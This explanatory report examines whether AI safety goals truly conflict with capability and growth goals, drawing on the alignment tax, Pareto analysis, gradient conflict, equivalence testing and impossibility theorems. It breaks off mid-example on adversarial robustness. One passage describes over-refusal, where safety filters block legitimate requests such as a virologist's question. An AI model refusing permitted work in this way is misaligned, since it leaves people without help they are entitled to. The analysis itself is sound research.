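# How to Test Whether AI Safety Goals Really Conflict with Capability and Growth Goals

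## What is said to conflict with what

AI safety is the work of preventing harm from artificial intelligence systems. The harm may come from people who misuse a system, from the system's own conduct, or from a loss of human control over systems that act with little supervision. Much of this work happens inside the companies that build the systems, which also compete to make them more capable and to sell them. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether these aims conflict. Some say precautions make systems less capable, take time or reduce revenue, while others say a safe product is a better product. The answer affects decisions such as how long to test a model before release and how much protection a law should require. A company that wrongly believes precautions have these drawbacks will take needless risks. If the drawbacks are real and a policy assumes there are none,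 the policy is likely to fail when somebody has to bear them.

### Three kinds of goal

A safety goal is a stated target for reducing harm from an AI system. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has several in its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks. The policy sets thresholds for what a model can do and how people use it, and requires corresponding security measures and limits on deployment when those thresholds are reached.

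A capability goal is a stated target for what a system can do, usually measured by completed tasks or by scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems. A typical example is leading the public programming benchmarks. Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, reports that new models from OpenAI and Google beat Claude on some of these benchmarks, but that Anthropic retook most of the leaderboards with its next release in late November 2025.

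A growth goal concerns users, revenue, market share or, for a whole economy, output. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for example, has spoken of keeping a "10x revenue curve" going. *Anthropic was supposed to be a 'safe' alternative to OpenAI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company's run-rate revenue (current sales projected over a full year) was $14 billion in February 2026 and had grown tenfold in each of the previous three years.

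Capability and growth tend to move together. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reported that more than 80 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the quarter before its October 2026 share prospectus came from models less than six months old, so a company that falls behind on capability can expect to lose sales quite soon. But they are separate goals. An IBM executive told Kahn that a programming product built only on Claude would probably have failed on price, however good the model. A safety filter that doubled the cost of running a model would lose customers without changing the model's abilities.

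A company can meet a safety threshold and move on, at least until its models become more capable, but growth has no endpoint. So in practice, the dispute is often about how much capability or growth is still possible once a given threshold is in force.

### How developers build and release a language model

A language model is a program that produces text, including computer code, one small piece at a time. In pretraining, the developer runs enormous amounts of text through the model and adjusts the numbers inside it, called weights, so that it gets better at predicting what comes next. The model acquires most of its general abilities at this stage, which UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) describes as the most expensive and time-consuming.

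A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions, so developers train it further. In training on human feedback, people compare several answers to the same request and mark the one they prefer. The developer uses these judgements to build a scoring program, then adjusts the model toward answers that score well. Raters can prefer answers that explain clearly and answers that refuse dangerous requests, so the same procedure shapes both usefulness and safety.

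Reinforcement learning improves a model by trial and reward. The reward can be a score from human feedback, but for programming and mathematics, developers often use automatic checks instead. The model attempts a problem many times, and training makes attempts like those that passed more likely.

At release, the developer adds safeguards around the model. According to Kahn, Anthropic uses separate models to screen users' requests and Claude's answers, employs testers to look for weaknesses, and investigates users whose requests look suspicious. The company also keeps certain material, such as scientific papers on potentially dangerous viruses, out of the initial training data.

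### Four claims behind one phrase

Because safety work enters at so many points, the sentence "safety conflicts with progress" can mean at least four things.

The claimed conflict can mean that safety training makes a model less capable. A model uses the same weights for every task, so training it to refuse requests for weapon designs might also make it worse at arithmetic or coding. To check this, a researcher needs the same model with and without the safety training, and a set of tasks on which to compare the two versions.

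The claimed conflict can be that safeguards make a product less useful. The model keeps its abilities, but customers cannot always use them. For example, a filter may mistake a virologist's legitimate question about a pathogen for a dangerous one and block it. Researchers call this over-refusal. Screening may also add delay and running costs. Benchmarks run on the model without its safeguards would not show these effects.

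A conflict between safety and capability goals can mean that safety work takes resources from other work. Chips, engineers and time are limited, so assigning a team to security leaves fewer people to build the next model. According to UA.News, Anthropic had already moved dozens of engineers from capability work to safety and related teams when it postponed a pretraining run in November 2026. The loss to capability work is whatever those engineers would otherwise have built, which is hard to observe because nobody built it.

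Finally, it can mean that a cautious developer falls behind its rivals. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, explains that every week one company holds back, its rivals can release something better and win over customers, investors and researchers, so no company wants to slow down first, even if all of them agree that slower would be safer. She points out that OpenAI revised its safety framework in 2025 to allow looser requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. Anthropic gave investors a similar warning in a prospectus quoted by Yeni Şafak, saying that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" who work without such limits. Because this disadvantage is relative, a developer would avoid much of it if its rivals took the same precautions.

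Each of these four claims can be true or false independently of the others. For example, a month of extra testing may leave a model exactly as capable as before but let a competitor take the market, and safety training may lower a model's benchmark score by a few points without any customer noticing. The problems also need different remedies. Better training methods might fix a loss of ability, and more accurate filters might fix over-refusal, but neither does much about a race, for which the usual proposals are agreements between companies or laws that bind them all. Evidence for one claim therefore does little to support another, and treating the four as one causes a good deal of confusion.

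### The alignment tax

Researchers have a name for the price of safety. Alignment means making an AI system act as its developers and users intend, and the alignment tax is the extra cost of building an aligned system compared with an unaligned one. Some writers say "safety tax" instead. The word suggests money, but LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, an entry on a discussion site where much early writing on the subject appeared, also counts developers' time, computing power and lost performance. At one end of its scale is "No Tax", where an aligned system performs as well as any other and nobody has a reason to deploy an unaligned one. At the other is "Max Tax", where alignment costs all of the system's performance. (The tax could in principle also be negative, if work on safety improves the model.)

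The idea goes back to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, who in 2017 described safety as taking extra time. He imagined two projects with the same ideas about how to build capable AI and similar computing power. One takes every shortcut, while the other hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 percent. Yudkowsky claimed that the careful project would ordinarily take at least 50 percent longer or two years longer, whichever is less.

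Yudkowsky argued, as a software manager might, that careful projects build extra components for monitoring, test more, wait for more approvals, and turn down quick solutions that might fail badly. He compared them to rocketry, where by his account most of the cost goes into keeping the rocket from exploding, and to NASA software written almost without errors at a hundred times the usual cost per line. These comparisons rest on his impression of other fields, not on measurements of AI projects. They make some extra cost plausible but are little help in judging whether 50 percent is the right figure.

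The phrase "alignment tax" came from Yudkowsky by way of Paul Christiano, who helped develop training on human feedback. According to EA Forum's *Alignment tax*, Christiano distinguished two approaches in an April 2020 talk. One is to get developers to pay the tax, by persuading them individually or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce the tax, by making existing methods easier to align or advancing methods that are already easy to align.

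Estimates of the tax are hard to compare because they use different units. A loss of performance cannot exceed 100 percent, but the extra time or money needed to build the safe version has no upper limit, and it is infinite if nobody knows how to build that version. A study that finds no loss on benchmarks has measured one component of the tax and does not test Yudkowsky's claim about development time.

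### Three positions

Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of artificial general intelligence (AI that could do most of the intellectual work people do), argues that some trade-off is unavoidable. He pictures a dial that trades safety against capability, and he finds such dials nearly everywhere. For example, a system that must wait for people to study and approve its plans gets less done than one that may act on plans nobody understands. Unfiltered internet access, money and spare computers make a system more capable but also make any failure harder to contain. A system that is very cautious about breaking laws and social customs will pass up some actions that would have been good and effective.

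Byrnes dislikes these dials because ambitious or desperate people will turn them the wrong way, but he thinks it is a mistake to reject a safety method just because it has one. He would first ask whether an unsafe system could do things that a safe one could never do, even with extra time and money. He would then ask whether the safe system would be too weak even to help with research on the safety of advanced AI. If both are true, he would reject the method. Otherwise, he would judge it by the size of its tax, with lower being better.

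Koen Holtman objected to that last step. He thought society needs dials whose settings outsiders can check and enforce, and that the cost to the companies is secondary. Byrnes agreed that outside checks would help but maintained that the size of the tax matters, because enforcement is never perfect and more people will comply with a tax of 0.1 percent than with one of 80 percent.

To establish a conflict in practice, Byrnes would have to show that safety requires going past the point where more safety comes at the expense of other goals. His own discussion of testing before release leaves open the possibility that it doesn't. Some testing helps developers understand and improve their model, and more testing reduces capability only beyond a certain amount. A company below that amount could improve both safety and capability by testing more.

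Amodei argues that safety helps sales. "Businesses value trust and reliability," he told Kahn, describing synergies between Anthropic's safety research and the models that companies want to buy. A bank that puts a model in front of its customers does not want it to reveal secrets or follow a stranger's malicious instructions, so the bank also benefits from research on making models do what people intend. Amodei also says that companies that depend on consumers' attention have a reason to make their products addictive, while companies that sell to businesses share their customers' interest in a dependable tool. *Going faster will only slow AI down* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, extends the argument to the whole industry, warning that without stronger safeguards, a disaster could provoke a public backlash and excessive regulation.

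Amodei's claim holds only if safety itself is one of the reasons customers buy. Kahn also reports that Claude won business largely because it outperformed its rivals at tasks such as programming, so sales figures alone cannot show whether safety mattered to customers. The claim also requires the reliability that customers pay for to overlap with the safety that prevents serious harm. The two may differ, because a model that follows instructions faithfully could follow a criminal's too. SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* proposed the stock market as a test, reasoning that a premium valuation for Anthropic would show a preference for safety over speed. But a share price reflects everything investors believe about a company, including much that is unrelated to safety.

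In February 2026, in the interview that Quiroz-Gutierrez covered, Amodei described "an incredible amount of commercial pressure" and said that Anthropic's safety work made it harder to bear. Safety could still help the business if some safety work attracts customers and further safety work does not.

Industry insiders who spoke to Axios in September 2026 were more pessimistic, saying that the race for supremacy in AI might be impossible to reconcile with the push for safety (Mills, 2026, *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*). Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, an investment they can recover only by outpacing competitors. David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, sees a similar tension in Anthropic's share offering. He told CBS News that Anthropic wants shareholders to pay for its part in a race towards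 AI that acts more independently, even though it admits that safety may not keep up with what the models can do (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now heads the AI Futures Project, went further in Mills's article, saying he does not believe anyone can scale AI safely. That claim covers even a developer with no commercial motive. The argument from commercial stakes is about what companies will choose, so it could be right even if they had a safe and profitable option. Others whom Mills cites reject both claims. Akshay Krishnaswamy, chief architect at the software company Palantir, expects people to work out how to scale these models safely, and President Trump is among those who say legal liability gives companies a reason to make safe products.

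The sums at stake show how strongly companies are tempted to put commercial goals ahead of safety. To show that companies actually do this, the pessimists need cases in which a company knew of a safer course, could have taken it, and declined for commercial reasons. Rodriguez gives a possible example from 2026, when outside testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Whether this case counts depends on whether OpenAI went ahead for commercial reasons and whether waiting would have given the testers a clearer answer.

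## How to tell a real conflict from an apparent one

Byrnes and Amodei could both be right, because they may be describing companies in different positions. Finding out whether a company can still improve both safety and capability requires comparing its current practices with the alternatives available to it. Economists and engineers have precise terms for that comparison.

### Trade-offs, mutually exclusive targets and shadow prices

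Let x be an option open to a developer, such as a training recipe with a set of safeguards. C(x) is the option's capability score and S(x) is its safety score, with higher scores better on both. One option dominates another if it scores at least as well on both goals and better on at least one. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option dominates it. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (He and Maghsudi, 2025) applies this definition to models with any number of objectives. The Pareto-optimal options form the Pareto frontier.

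A developer whose current option is on the frontier faces a trade-off, because any option that raises one score lowers the other. The exception is when a single option is best on both goals, in which case there is no trade-off. A developer whose current option is off the frontier has slack and can raise at least one score without lowering the other.

Showing that two targets are mutually exclusive requires different evidence from showing that safety and capability trade off. Suppose a developer wants capability of at least c* and safety of at least s*. The targets are mutually exclusive if no option x has both C(x) ≥ c* and S(x) ≥ s*. A developer can face a trade-off everywhere on the frontier and still meet modest targets for both goals, or have plenty of slack and still fail to meet very ambitious ones.

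Both ideas fit into one function. Let V(s) be the best capability that a developer can get at safety level s or above:

V(s) = max { C(x) : S(x) ≥ s }

Raising s can only remove options from the list, so V(s) stays the same or falls. The targets c* and s* are mutually exclusive exactly when V(s*) is less than c*. The shadow price of safety is the rate at which V falls as the requirement rises, or −V′(s) where the curve is smooth. For a short list of separate options, the nearest equivalent is the capability lost divided by the safety gained in moving from one frontier option to the next. The shadow price is zero when the most capable option already meets the safety requirement, because the requirement then doesn't limit capability.

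A shadow price depends on the scales used. Doubling every safety score would halve the shadow price per point, even though the models hadn't changed. Dominance depends only on which score is higher, so changing the scale doesn't affect it as long as the scores stay in the same order.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer's current practice scores 72 for capability and 70 for safety, and its engineers have found three alternatives, A, B and C. Someone later invents a fourth, E.

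| Option | Capability | Safety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Present practice | 72 | 70 |
| A | 80 | 60 |
| B | 78 | 75 |
| C | 70 | 90 |
| E (new method) | 77 | 88 |

B beats present practice by 6 points on capability and 5 on safety, so the developer could improve both at once. Anyone there who said that more safety had to mean less capability was wrong. None of A, B and C dominates another, so these three make up the frontier before E arrives. Moving from A to B gains 15 points of safety and loses 2 of capability, or about 0.13 points of capability per point of safety. Moving from B to C gains another 15 points of safety but loses 8 of capability, or about 0.53 per point, which is four times as much.

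Anyone who uses present practice as the baseline will miscalculate how much capability must be given up for each point of safety. Moving from present practice to C gains 20 points of safety and loses only 2 of capability, an apparent loss of 0.1 per point, because present practice was already wasting capability that B would have delivered. Moving from present practice to A gains 8 points of capability and loses 10 of safety, which makes each point of safety appear to require giving up 0.8 points of capability. A before-and-after comparison can therefore understate or overstate the capability lost per point of safety, depending on where the developer started and which way it moved.

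Now suppose the managers ask for capability of 75 and safety of 85. Only C, among the original options, is safe enough, so V(85) is 70 and both targets can't be met. Splitting requests between B and C would not help, because a mixture with an average safety of 85 would have an average capability of only about 72.7.

E scores 77 on capability and 88 on safety, so V(85) rises to 77 and the developer can meet both targets. The engineers who said the targets were mutually exclusive were right about the methods they knew, but the goals were compatible. E doesn't remove the trade-off, though, because a new method can reach one level of safety with little loss of capability and still leave a large loss at the next. Going from B to E loses 1 point of capability and gains 13 of safety, but going from E to C loses 7 points of capability for the last 2 of safety, or 3.5 per point.

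A common way to choose between options is to multiply each score by a weight, add the results and pick the highest total. Once E is on the list, no choice of weights selects B, although B is still on the frontier, so a developer who varied the weights and plotted the winners would never see it. He and Maghsudi criticise weighted sums more broadly, because the result depends heavily on weights that people often choose subjectively, and because it can favour some objectives while neglecting others.

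### Conflict inside a training run

During training, a developer has one model to improve in many small steps, rather than a list of finished options to choose from. The training program calculates how fast a change to each weight would change the loss, a number that is higher when the model does worse. The gradient is the list of these rates, and each training step moves the weights in the opposite direction. A model with two objectives has two gradients, g_C for capability and g_S for safety.

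A safety step of small size η changes the capability loss by roughly −η(g_C · g_S), where the dot means multiplying the two gradients weight by weight and summing. The step therefore improves capability if the product is positive and worsens it if the product is negative. *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* (2020) defines conflict as a negative cosine similarity, which occurs when the product is negative and the angle between the gradients is more than 90 degrees. The paper treats conflict as especially harmful when one gradient is much larger than the other and the loss curves sharply, so that a step's effects differ from those estimated from the gradient.

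Even when gradients conflict, a step may exist that improves both objectives. In a toy model with two weights, suppose g_C is (1, 0) and g_S is (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1, so an ordinary safety step damages capability. But capability depends only on the first weight, so lowering the second improves safety without changing capability. Lowering the first weight slightly as well improves both.

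Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, built a training method on this idea. They calculate gradients on small sets of general tasks, such as reasoning, coding and truthfulness, and remove the part of each safety gradient that lies along those task gradients. To a first approximation, the remaining step improves safety without affecting the tasks. When they added the method to standard two-stage safety training, the average gain across their tests rose from 34.0 to 42.7 percent for a Qwen model and from 19.7 to 33.0 percent for a Llama model. That average combines safety with truthfulness, helpfulness and robustness, so it could rise even if one of them fell. Still, it suggests that the standard training had left room to improve some of these goals without sacrificing others. Sun and colleagues say that interference between gradients is only one source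 of the alignment tax, along with poor data, badly adjusted refusals and other causes.

Pareto stationarity is a stricter condition than gradient conflict. A model is Pareto stationary if no small step improves all its objectives to first order. The usual formal definition requires nonnegative weights c₁, c₂, … that sum to 1 and satisfy c₁g₁ + c₂g₂ + … = 0, where g₁, g₂, … are the objectives' gradients. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or at least one of them is zero.

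A developer can check for stationarity by finding the shortest weighted average of the gradients. If its length is zero, the model is stationary. If not, a small step against it improves every objective. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) proves that its update rule also finds such a step whenever the model is not stationary. The check takes a lot of computation for large models. For ten objectives and ten billion weights, He and Maghsudi estimate about a trillion computations, and they propose an approximation that needs far fewer.

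Their abstract overstates the case when it describes a stationary point as one "where no objective can be improved without degrading at least one other". The definition in the body of their paper correctly calls stationarity a necessary condition for Pareto optimality. If the objectives are smooth, every Pareto-optimal model is stationary, as *Multilingual Fine-Tuning via Localized Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2026) also notes, but a stationary model need not be Pareto optimal. Someone on a small hill in fog finds that every step leads down, even if there is a mountain a mile away. Similarly, a much larger change to the weights might improve both objectives. The developer could also use different pretraining data, a bigger model or a separate filter, and the current model's gradients don't reflect any of these options.

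Gradients can therefore prove that there is slack, but not that a conflict is real. In one experiment, He and Maghsudi trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write text that was both positive and long. Their method scored higher on both objectives than training on a fixed weighted sum, so the weighted sum had not reached the frontier. Neither objective is a safety goal, but *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) also reports better trade-offs on safety training than earlier methods of its type, across several model families.

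### Five tests

A claim that two targets can't both be met depends on which options people have tried, how high they set the safety requirement, how much they can spend, what their rivals do and how they measure the results. Changing each of these in turn gives five tests. The grouping is this report's own.

The dominance test is to look for an option that is better than present practice on both goals. A single example, such as B above, proves that present practice could be improved on both. Failing to find one proves much less, because people can only search among the methods they know. Showing that no such option can exist requires an impossibility proof, which holds only under its stated assumptions. The comparison also has to include every goal that matters. If B needed twice as many chips for each answer, it would still beat present practice on capability and safety but might do worse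 on growth.

In the removal test, the developer drops the safety requirement and sees whether the other goal improves. It has to search again for the best option after dropping the requirement, since a recipe designed around a safeguard may not be the best one without it. If the other goal doesn't improve, the requirement isn't limiting it at that level. If it does improve, part of the gain may have been available without dropping the requirement. Suppose a developer drops a safety requirement of 70 and gains 8 points of capability by moving from present practice to A. If it could have gained 6 points by moving to B, which meets the requirement, then only the other 2 points come from dropping it.

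We can test a conflict by checking whether it disappears when the budget grows. Suppose a developer with 20 testers cannot finish its safety tests and release its model by June, but with 40 testers it could. The goals are then compatible, although the conflict remains real for a company that cannot find 20 more testers. A larger budget can also make both targets attainable without reducing the capability given up for safety, since the developer could have spent the extra money on capability instead. To measure that loss, the developer would have to compare the best capability it could achieve with the larger budget under the strict safety requirement and under the loose one.

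When a conflict seems to come from competition, the coordination test is to check whether it would go away if rivals took the same precaution. For example, a developer might lose 10 percent of its customers if it waited a month alone, but only 1 percent if everyone waited. Nine of those ten percentage points come from the race between developers. The result also depends on how the developer has stated its goal. An equal delay for everyone doesn't change who leads the benchmarks, but a developer that wants a model that can design a particular drug by next year loses a month whatever its rivals do. The test cannot show that rivals would agree to wait or keep their word. And because nobody can observe the same month both with and without a general pause, the result usually depends on a model or a guess.

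The measurement test is to check whether the conflict remains under another metric and over a longer period. In *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, Singh (2026) rescored the same model output, changing only the rule for extracting the final answer, and reported accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 23.2 to 56.6 percent. This was one model on one task, but if safety training changed how a model phrased its answers, a bad extraction rule could make it look as if the model had lost much of its ability when it had lost none.

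Measuring over a longer period can make an apparent conflict disappear or reveal a hidden one. A delay that looks harmful this quarter may prove worthwhile if it prevents an accident next year. Losses too small to see in one release may also add up over many. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) leaves this possibility open for its own results on repeated rounds of revision. The measurement test is also easy to abuse, because someone who tries enough metrics will eventually find one on which the conflict disappears. Researchers should therefore choose the alternative metrics before they see the results.

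The test that makes a conflict disappear also shows what could resolve it, such as more money or an agreement with rivals. A conflict that remains after all five tests is real as far as anyone can tell with current methods.

### "No detectable cost" and "no cost"

The scores in the worked example were exact, but real scores come from a limited number of test questions. Suppose each score has a standard error of 1.5 points, meaning it would typically vary by about that much if the developer repeated the test with new questions. If the errors are independent, the difference between two scores has a standard error of √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points.

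B scored 1 point higher than E on capability, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −3.2 to 5.2 points. A developer that switched from B to E could truthfully report no statistically significant loss of capability, but the data would also be consistent with a loss of 5 points. The true gap would have to be about 2.8 standard errors, or 6 points, for the developer to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. To detect a 1-point gap as reliably, the developer would need about 35 times as many questions.

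A non-significant result therefore cannot establish that two models are equally good, as *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) explains. An equivalence test can show that they are equally good to within a margin, which the researcher first sets as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test assumes that the true difference is at least that large, in either direction, and the researcher concludes that the models are equivalent only if the data rule this out. The usual method is two one-sided tests (TOST). At the 5 percent level, it amounts to calculating a 90 percent confidence interval for the difference and checking that the whole interval lies inside the margin.

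For B and E, the 90 percent interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points. With a margin of 5 points, the two options count as equivalent on capability. With a margin of 3, the question stays open. A developer that looked at the interval first could simply choose 5, which is why the margin has to come before the data. (Someone who only worries about a loss, and would be happy with a gain, needs just one of the two tests.)

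A small difference can be detectable and still fall inside the margin. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) compared ratings of two systems' sound quality on a five-point scale, with a margin of 0.25 points. The average difference was 0.115, and the 90 percent interval ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The whole interval is above zero, so one system probably scored slightly higher, but by less than the margin. This is common with very large samples. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) had more than 11,000 paired trials, enough to detect a difference from chance that is far too small to matter.

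The hard part is choosing the margin. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) used 5 percentage points to compare eight models with similar scores, because the gap between those models and a better-performing group was 30 to 48 points. It also reported results for margins of 3 and 7 points, so readers could see whether the choice affected the conclusion. For safety training, a sensible margin might be the loss of capability at which customers would start to leave. A company that wants to claim that safety training doesn't reduce capability has an incentive to choose a wide margin.

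Some researchers avoid the choice by reporting the tightest margin their data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* and *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* both do this, but the latter warns that such a margin only rules out effects of a certain size or larger and does not establish equivalence. In one of its experiments, with 33 observations, the estimated effect was 0.08 standard deviations. The data could rule out only effects of about 0.43 or more, so the paper calls the result inconclusive.

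Claims that safety training doesn't reduce capability have the same form as claims that a compressed model, one shrunk to use less computing power, is as good as the original. Singh audited 16 claims about compressed models from papers, model descriptions and software documentation, and found that none had stated a numerical margin for equivalence in advance. He calculated that on MMLU, a large multiple-choice benchmark, certifying equivalence within 2 percentage points typically takes 2,164 questions, and within 1 point, 8,656. These figures apply when the true difference is zero and both models answer the same questions. A larger true difference would require more questions, and so would testing the models on separate sets.

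Singh also shows that equal totals can hide a lot of change. He tested two compressed versions of one model on 1,000 mathematics problems, and their average scores differed by only 0.58 percentage points. Yet only the first version was right on 9.1 percent of the problems, and only the second was right on another 8.5 percent. He chose this case because it was easy to read, and it was the most extreme of the eight in his experiment. But in published results from other compressed models, the models got different problems right in 128 of the 145 comparisons with identical totals. A model could likewise lose much of its chemistry ability during safety training and gain enough elsewhere to keep the same average, which would leave people who use it for chemistry worse off.

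### Two older methods

Software engineers dealt with conflicting goals long before anyone measured an alignment tax. *Managing conflicts in goal-driven requirements engineering* (van Lamsweerde, Darimont and Letier, 1998) describes a weak but common kind of conflict called divergence, in which goals are usually compatible and clash only under a particular boundary condition.

*Goal-Conflict Detection based on Temporal Satisfiability Checking* (Degiovanni, Ricci and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a mine pump that must be on when the water is high and off when there is methane in the mine. An operator can satisfy both rules for years, until high water and methane occur together. That combination is a boundary condition, which is a circumstance that makes it impossible to satisfy all the goals, given the facts about the setting. Dropping any one goal must remove the contradiction. The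 condition also must not merely restate that the goals fail, since every set of goals would then count as divergent.

Ordinary consistency checks miss this kind of conflict because they only look for one possible course of events in which every goal holds, such as one where the mine never has methane. Degiovanni and colleagues wrote a program that maps the ways of satisfying all the goals and then looks for circumstances outside that map. *ACoRe* (2023) describes the wider procedure, in which engineers find the boundary conditions, judge how likely and serious each one is, and then choose a remedy.

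The remedy may be narrow. In the requirements for the San Francisco Bay Area's rapid transit trains, a safety rule limited how far the commanded speed could exceed the train's actual speed, depending on the distance to the next obstacle. Another rule, meant for passengers' comfort, kept the commanded speed more than 7 miles per hour above the actual speed. The rules contradicted each other only when the safety limit was 7 miles per hour or less. Engineers could keep the safety rule and relax the comfort rule only then.

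Some of AI developers' goals diverge in the same way. A developer can keep both a promise to release a model on a certain date and a promise to wait for outside evaluators, unless the evaluation runs past that date. In the earlier notation, the list of options depends on the circumstances, and two targets may be compatible in almost all circumstances. A benchmark average would probably miss the exception. But the method treats each goal as something a system either satisfies or violates, so it cannot express losing 8 points of capability to gain 15 points of safety.

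Måns Nilsson, Dave Griggs and Martin Visbeck proposed a method that does allow for degrees in 2016. They wanted to help governments pursue the United Nations' 17 Sustainable Development Goals, which cover matters such as hunger, energy and climate, without letting progress on one undo progress on another. Their scale rates the effect of one goal on another:

| Score | Name | Meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
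| +3 | Indivisible | Inseparable from achieving the other goal |
| +2 | Reinforcing | Helps achieve the other goal |
| +1 | Enabling | Creates conditions that further the other goal |
| 0 | Consistent | Has no significant effect on the other goal |
| −1 | Constraining | Limits the options for the other goal |
| −2 | Counteracting | Clashes with the other goal |
| −3 | Cancelling | Makes the other goal impossible to reach |

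Raters also consider whether an effect is reversible, how strong and how certain it is, and whether it runs in both directions. Electricity at home helps children study, for example, but better schooling does not directly supply electricity. The Pareto frontier does not show this asymmetry, because it shows only which combinations are possible. An AI company could use the scale to record that a more capable model helps with safety research even if the research does nothing for capability.

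The negative scores correspond only loosely to the formal terms. A score of −3 resembles mutual exclusion, while −1 and −2 suggest a positive shadow price but not its size. The scores are also expert judgements about pairs of goals, so two raters who have different target levels in mind may disagree without noticing why. The scale is better for finding which pairs to measure carefully. Nilsson, Chisholm and colleagues (2018), in *Mapping interactions between the sustainable development goals*, treat understanding both trade-offs and positive interactions as fundamental to decisions about the goals.

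Nilsson, Griggs and Visbeck expected scores to vary from place to place and to change with technology. In the Nordic countries, the market for fuel crops gave farmers and forest owners new customers and made them more resilient, although people often assume that growing crops for fuel reduces the food supply because both need land. Electric cars that run on low-carbon power can make driving more compatible with climate goals. A score of −3 between two AI goals would be just as provisional, since a new method like E could make it out of date.

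## What would prove that two goals exclude each other

The engineers in the worked example had searched only the methods they knew, so a new method could prove them wrong. A valid proof that two targets are mutually exclusive covers every option, including those nobody has thought of yet, so no later invention can overturn it. Its assumptions may still turn out not to describe the case people care about.

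### Three kinds of fairness

Some courts use risk scores, which estimate the probability that a defendant will reoffend (in practice, that the police will arrest the person again). Critics of one commercial tool, COMPAS, found that it was more likely to rate Black defendants as riskier than they really were, and white defendants as less risky. Others replied that a given COMPAS score meant the same probability of reoffending for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that, with rare exceptions, no tool can satisfy both sides. They considered three conditions:

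- **Calibration within groups.** Among the people in each group who get a score of 0.3, 30 percent reoffend, and likewise for every other score.
- **Balance for the negative class.** People who don't reoffend get the same average score in both groups.
- **Balance for the positive class.** People who do reoffend get the same average score in both groups.

The theorem is that all three conditions can hold in only two cases. In the first, the tool predicts perfectly, giving a score of 1 to everyone who will reoffend and 0 to everyone else. In the second, the same fraction of each group reoffends, so the tool can meet the conditions by giving everyone that fraction as a score, though a judge would learn nothing from such a tool.

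The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose there are 100 people in each group, and 50 people in group 1 and 20 in group 2 will reoffend. Let x be the average score of those who won't reoffend and y the average score of those who will. The two balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. Calibration requires the scores in each group to add up to the number of people who will reoffend:

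50x + 50y = 50

80x + 20y = 20

The only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction.

Real tools are less accurate. If a calibrated tool gives reoffenders an average score of 0.7 in both groups, people who won't reoffend must average 0.3 in group 1 and 0.075 in group 2. A more accurate tool would lower both averages, but as long as it stayed calibrated and gave reoffenders the same average score in both groups, the first would remain four times the second until both reached zero.

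Few of the tests in the previous section could remove this conflict. The theorem covers every rule for turning facts about a person into a score, so a cleverer algorithm doesn't help. It holds even if the tool has the true probability of reoffending for each combination of facts, so a larger sample of past cases doesn't help either. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, which shows that allowing a tiny violation of each condition isn't enough to escape the problem. A tool can come close to meeting all three conditions only if its predictions are close to perfect or the two groups reoffend at close to the same rate.

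Dropping one condition can make the others achievable. Kleinberg and colleagues cite work by Hardt and co-authors, who gave up calibration and found ways to satisfy the balance conditions for yes-or-no predictions. The theorem doesn't show which condition matters least in a given setting, so people have to decide, and Kleinberg and colleagues deliberately make no recommendation.

### A proof about image classifiers

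The theorem about risk scores applies to any two groups that reoffend at different rates, and anyone can check whether they do. A dispute about image classifiers, programs that sort pictures into categories such as cats and trucks, involves assumptions that are harder to check.

An attacker can often make an accurate image classifier fail by changing an image's pixels so slightly that people don't notice. A classifier's standard accuracy, a capability goal, is the share of unaltered images it gets right. Its robust accuracy, a safety goal, is the share it still gets right after an attacker makes the most damaging change allowed. The usual limit is that no pixel may change by more than a small amount ε.

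The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the developer repeatedly finds the most damaging changes to the training images and trains the classifier on the altered versions. In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) found that this could improve standard accuracy when there were few training images, especially for handwritten digits, but reduced it with the full training sets. They wanted to know whether the method was at fault or the two goals were incompatible.

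"Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy" uses an invented classification task to show that the two goals could be incompatible. The task has two equally common labels, +1 and −1. Each example has one strong feature, which equals the correct label with probability p, and d weak features. Each weak feature is drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +η when the label is +1 and on −η when it is −1. Because η is tiny, a single weak feature reveals almost nothing about the label, but the average of many is very informative. With 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, the sign of their average gives the correct label about 99.9 percent of the time.

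An attacker who can change every feature by 2η, or 0.06 in this example, can make the weak features look as if they came from the other label. Their average then predicts the wrong label about 99.9 percent of the time. The strong feature is either +1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign.

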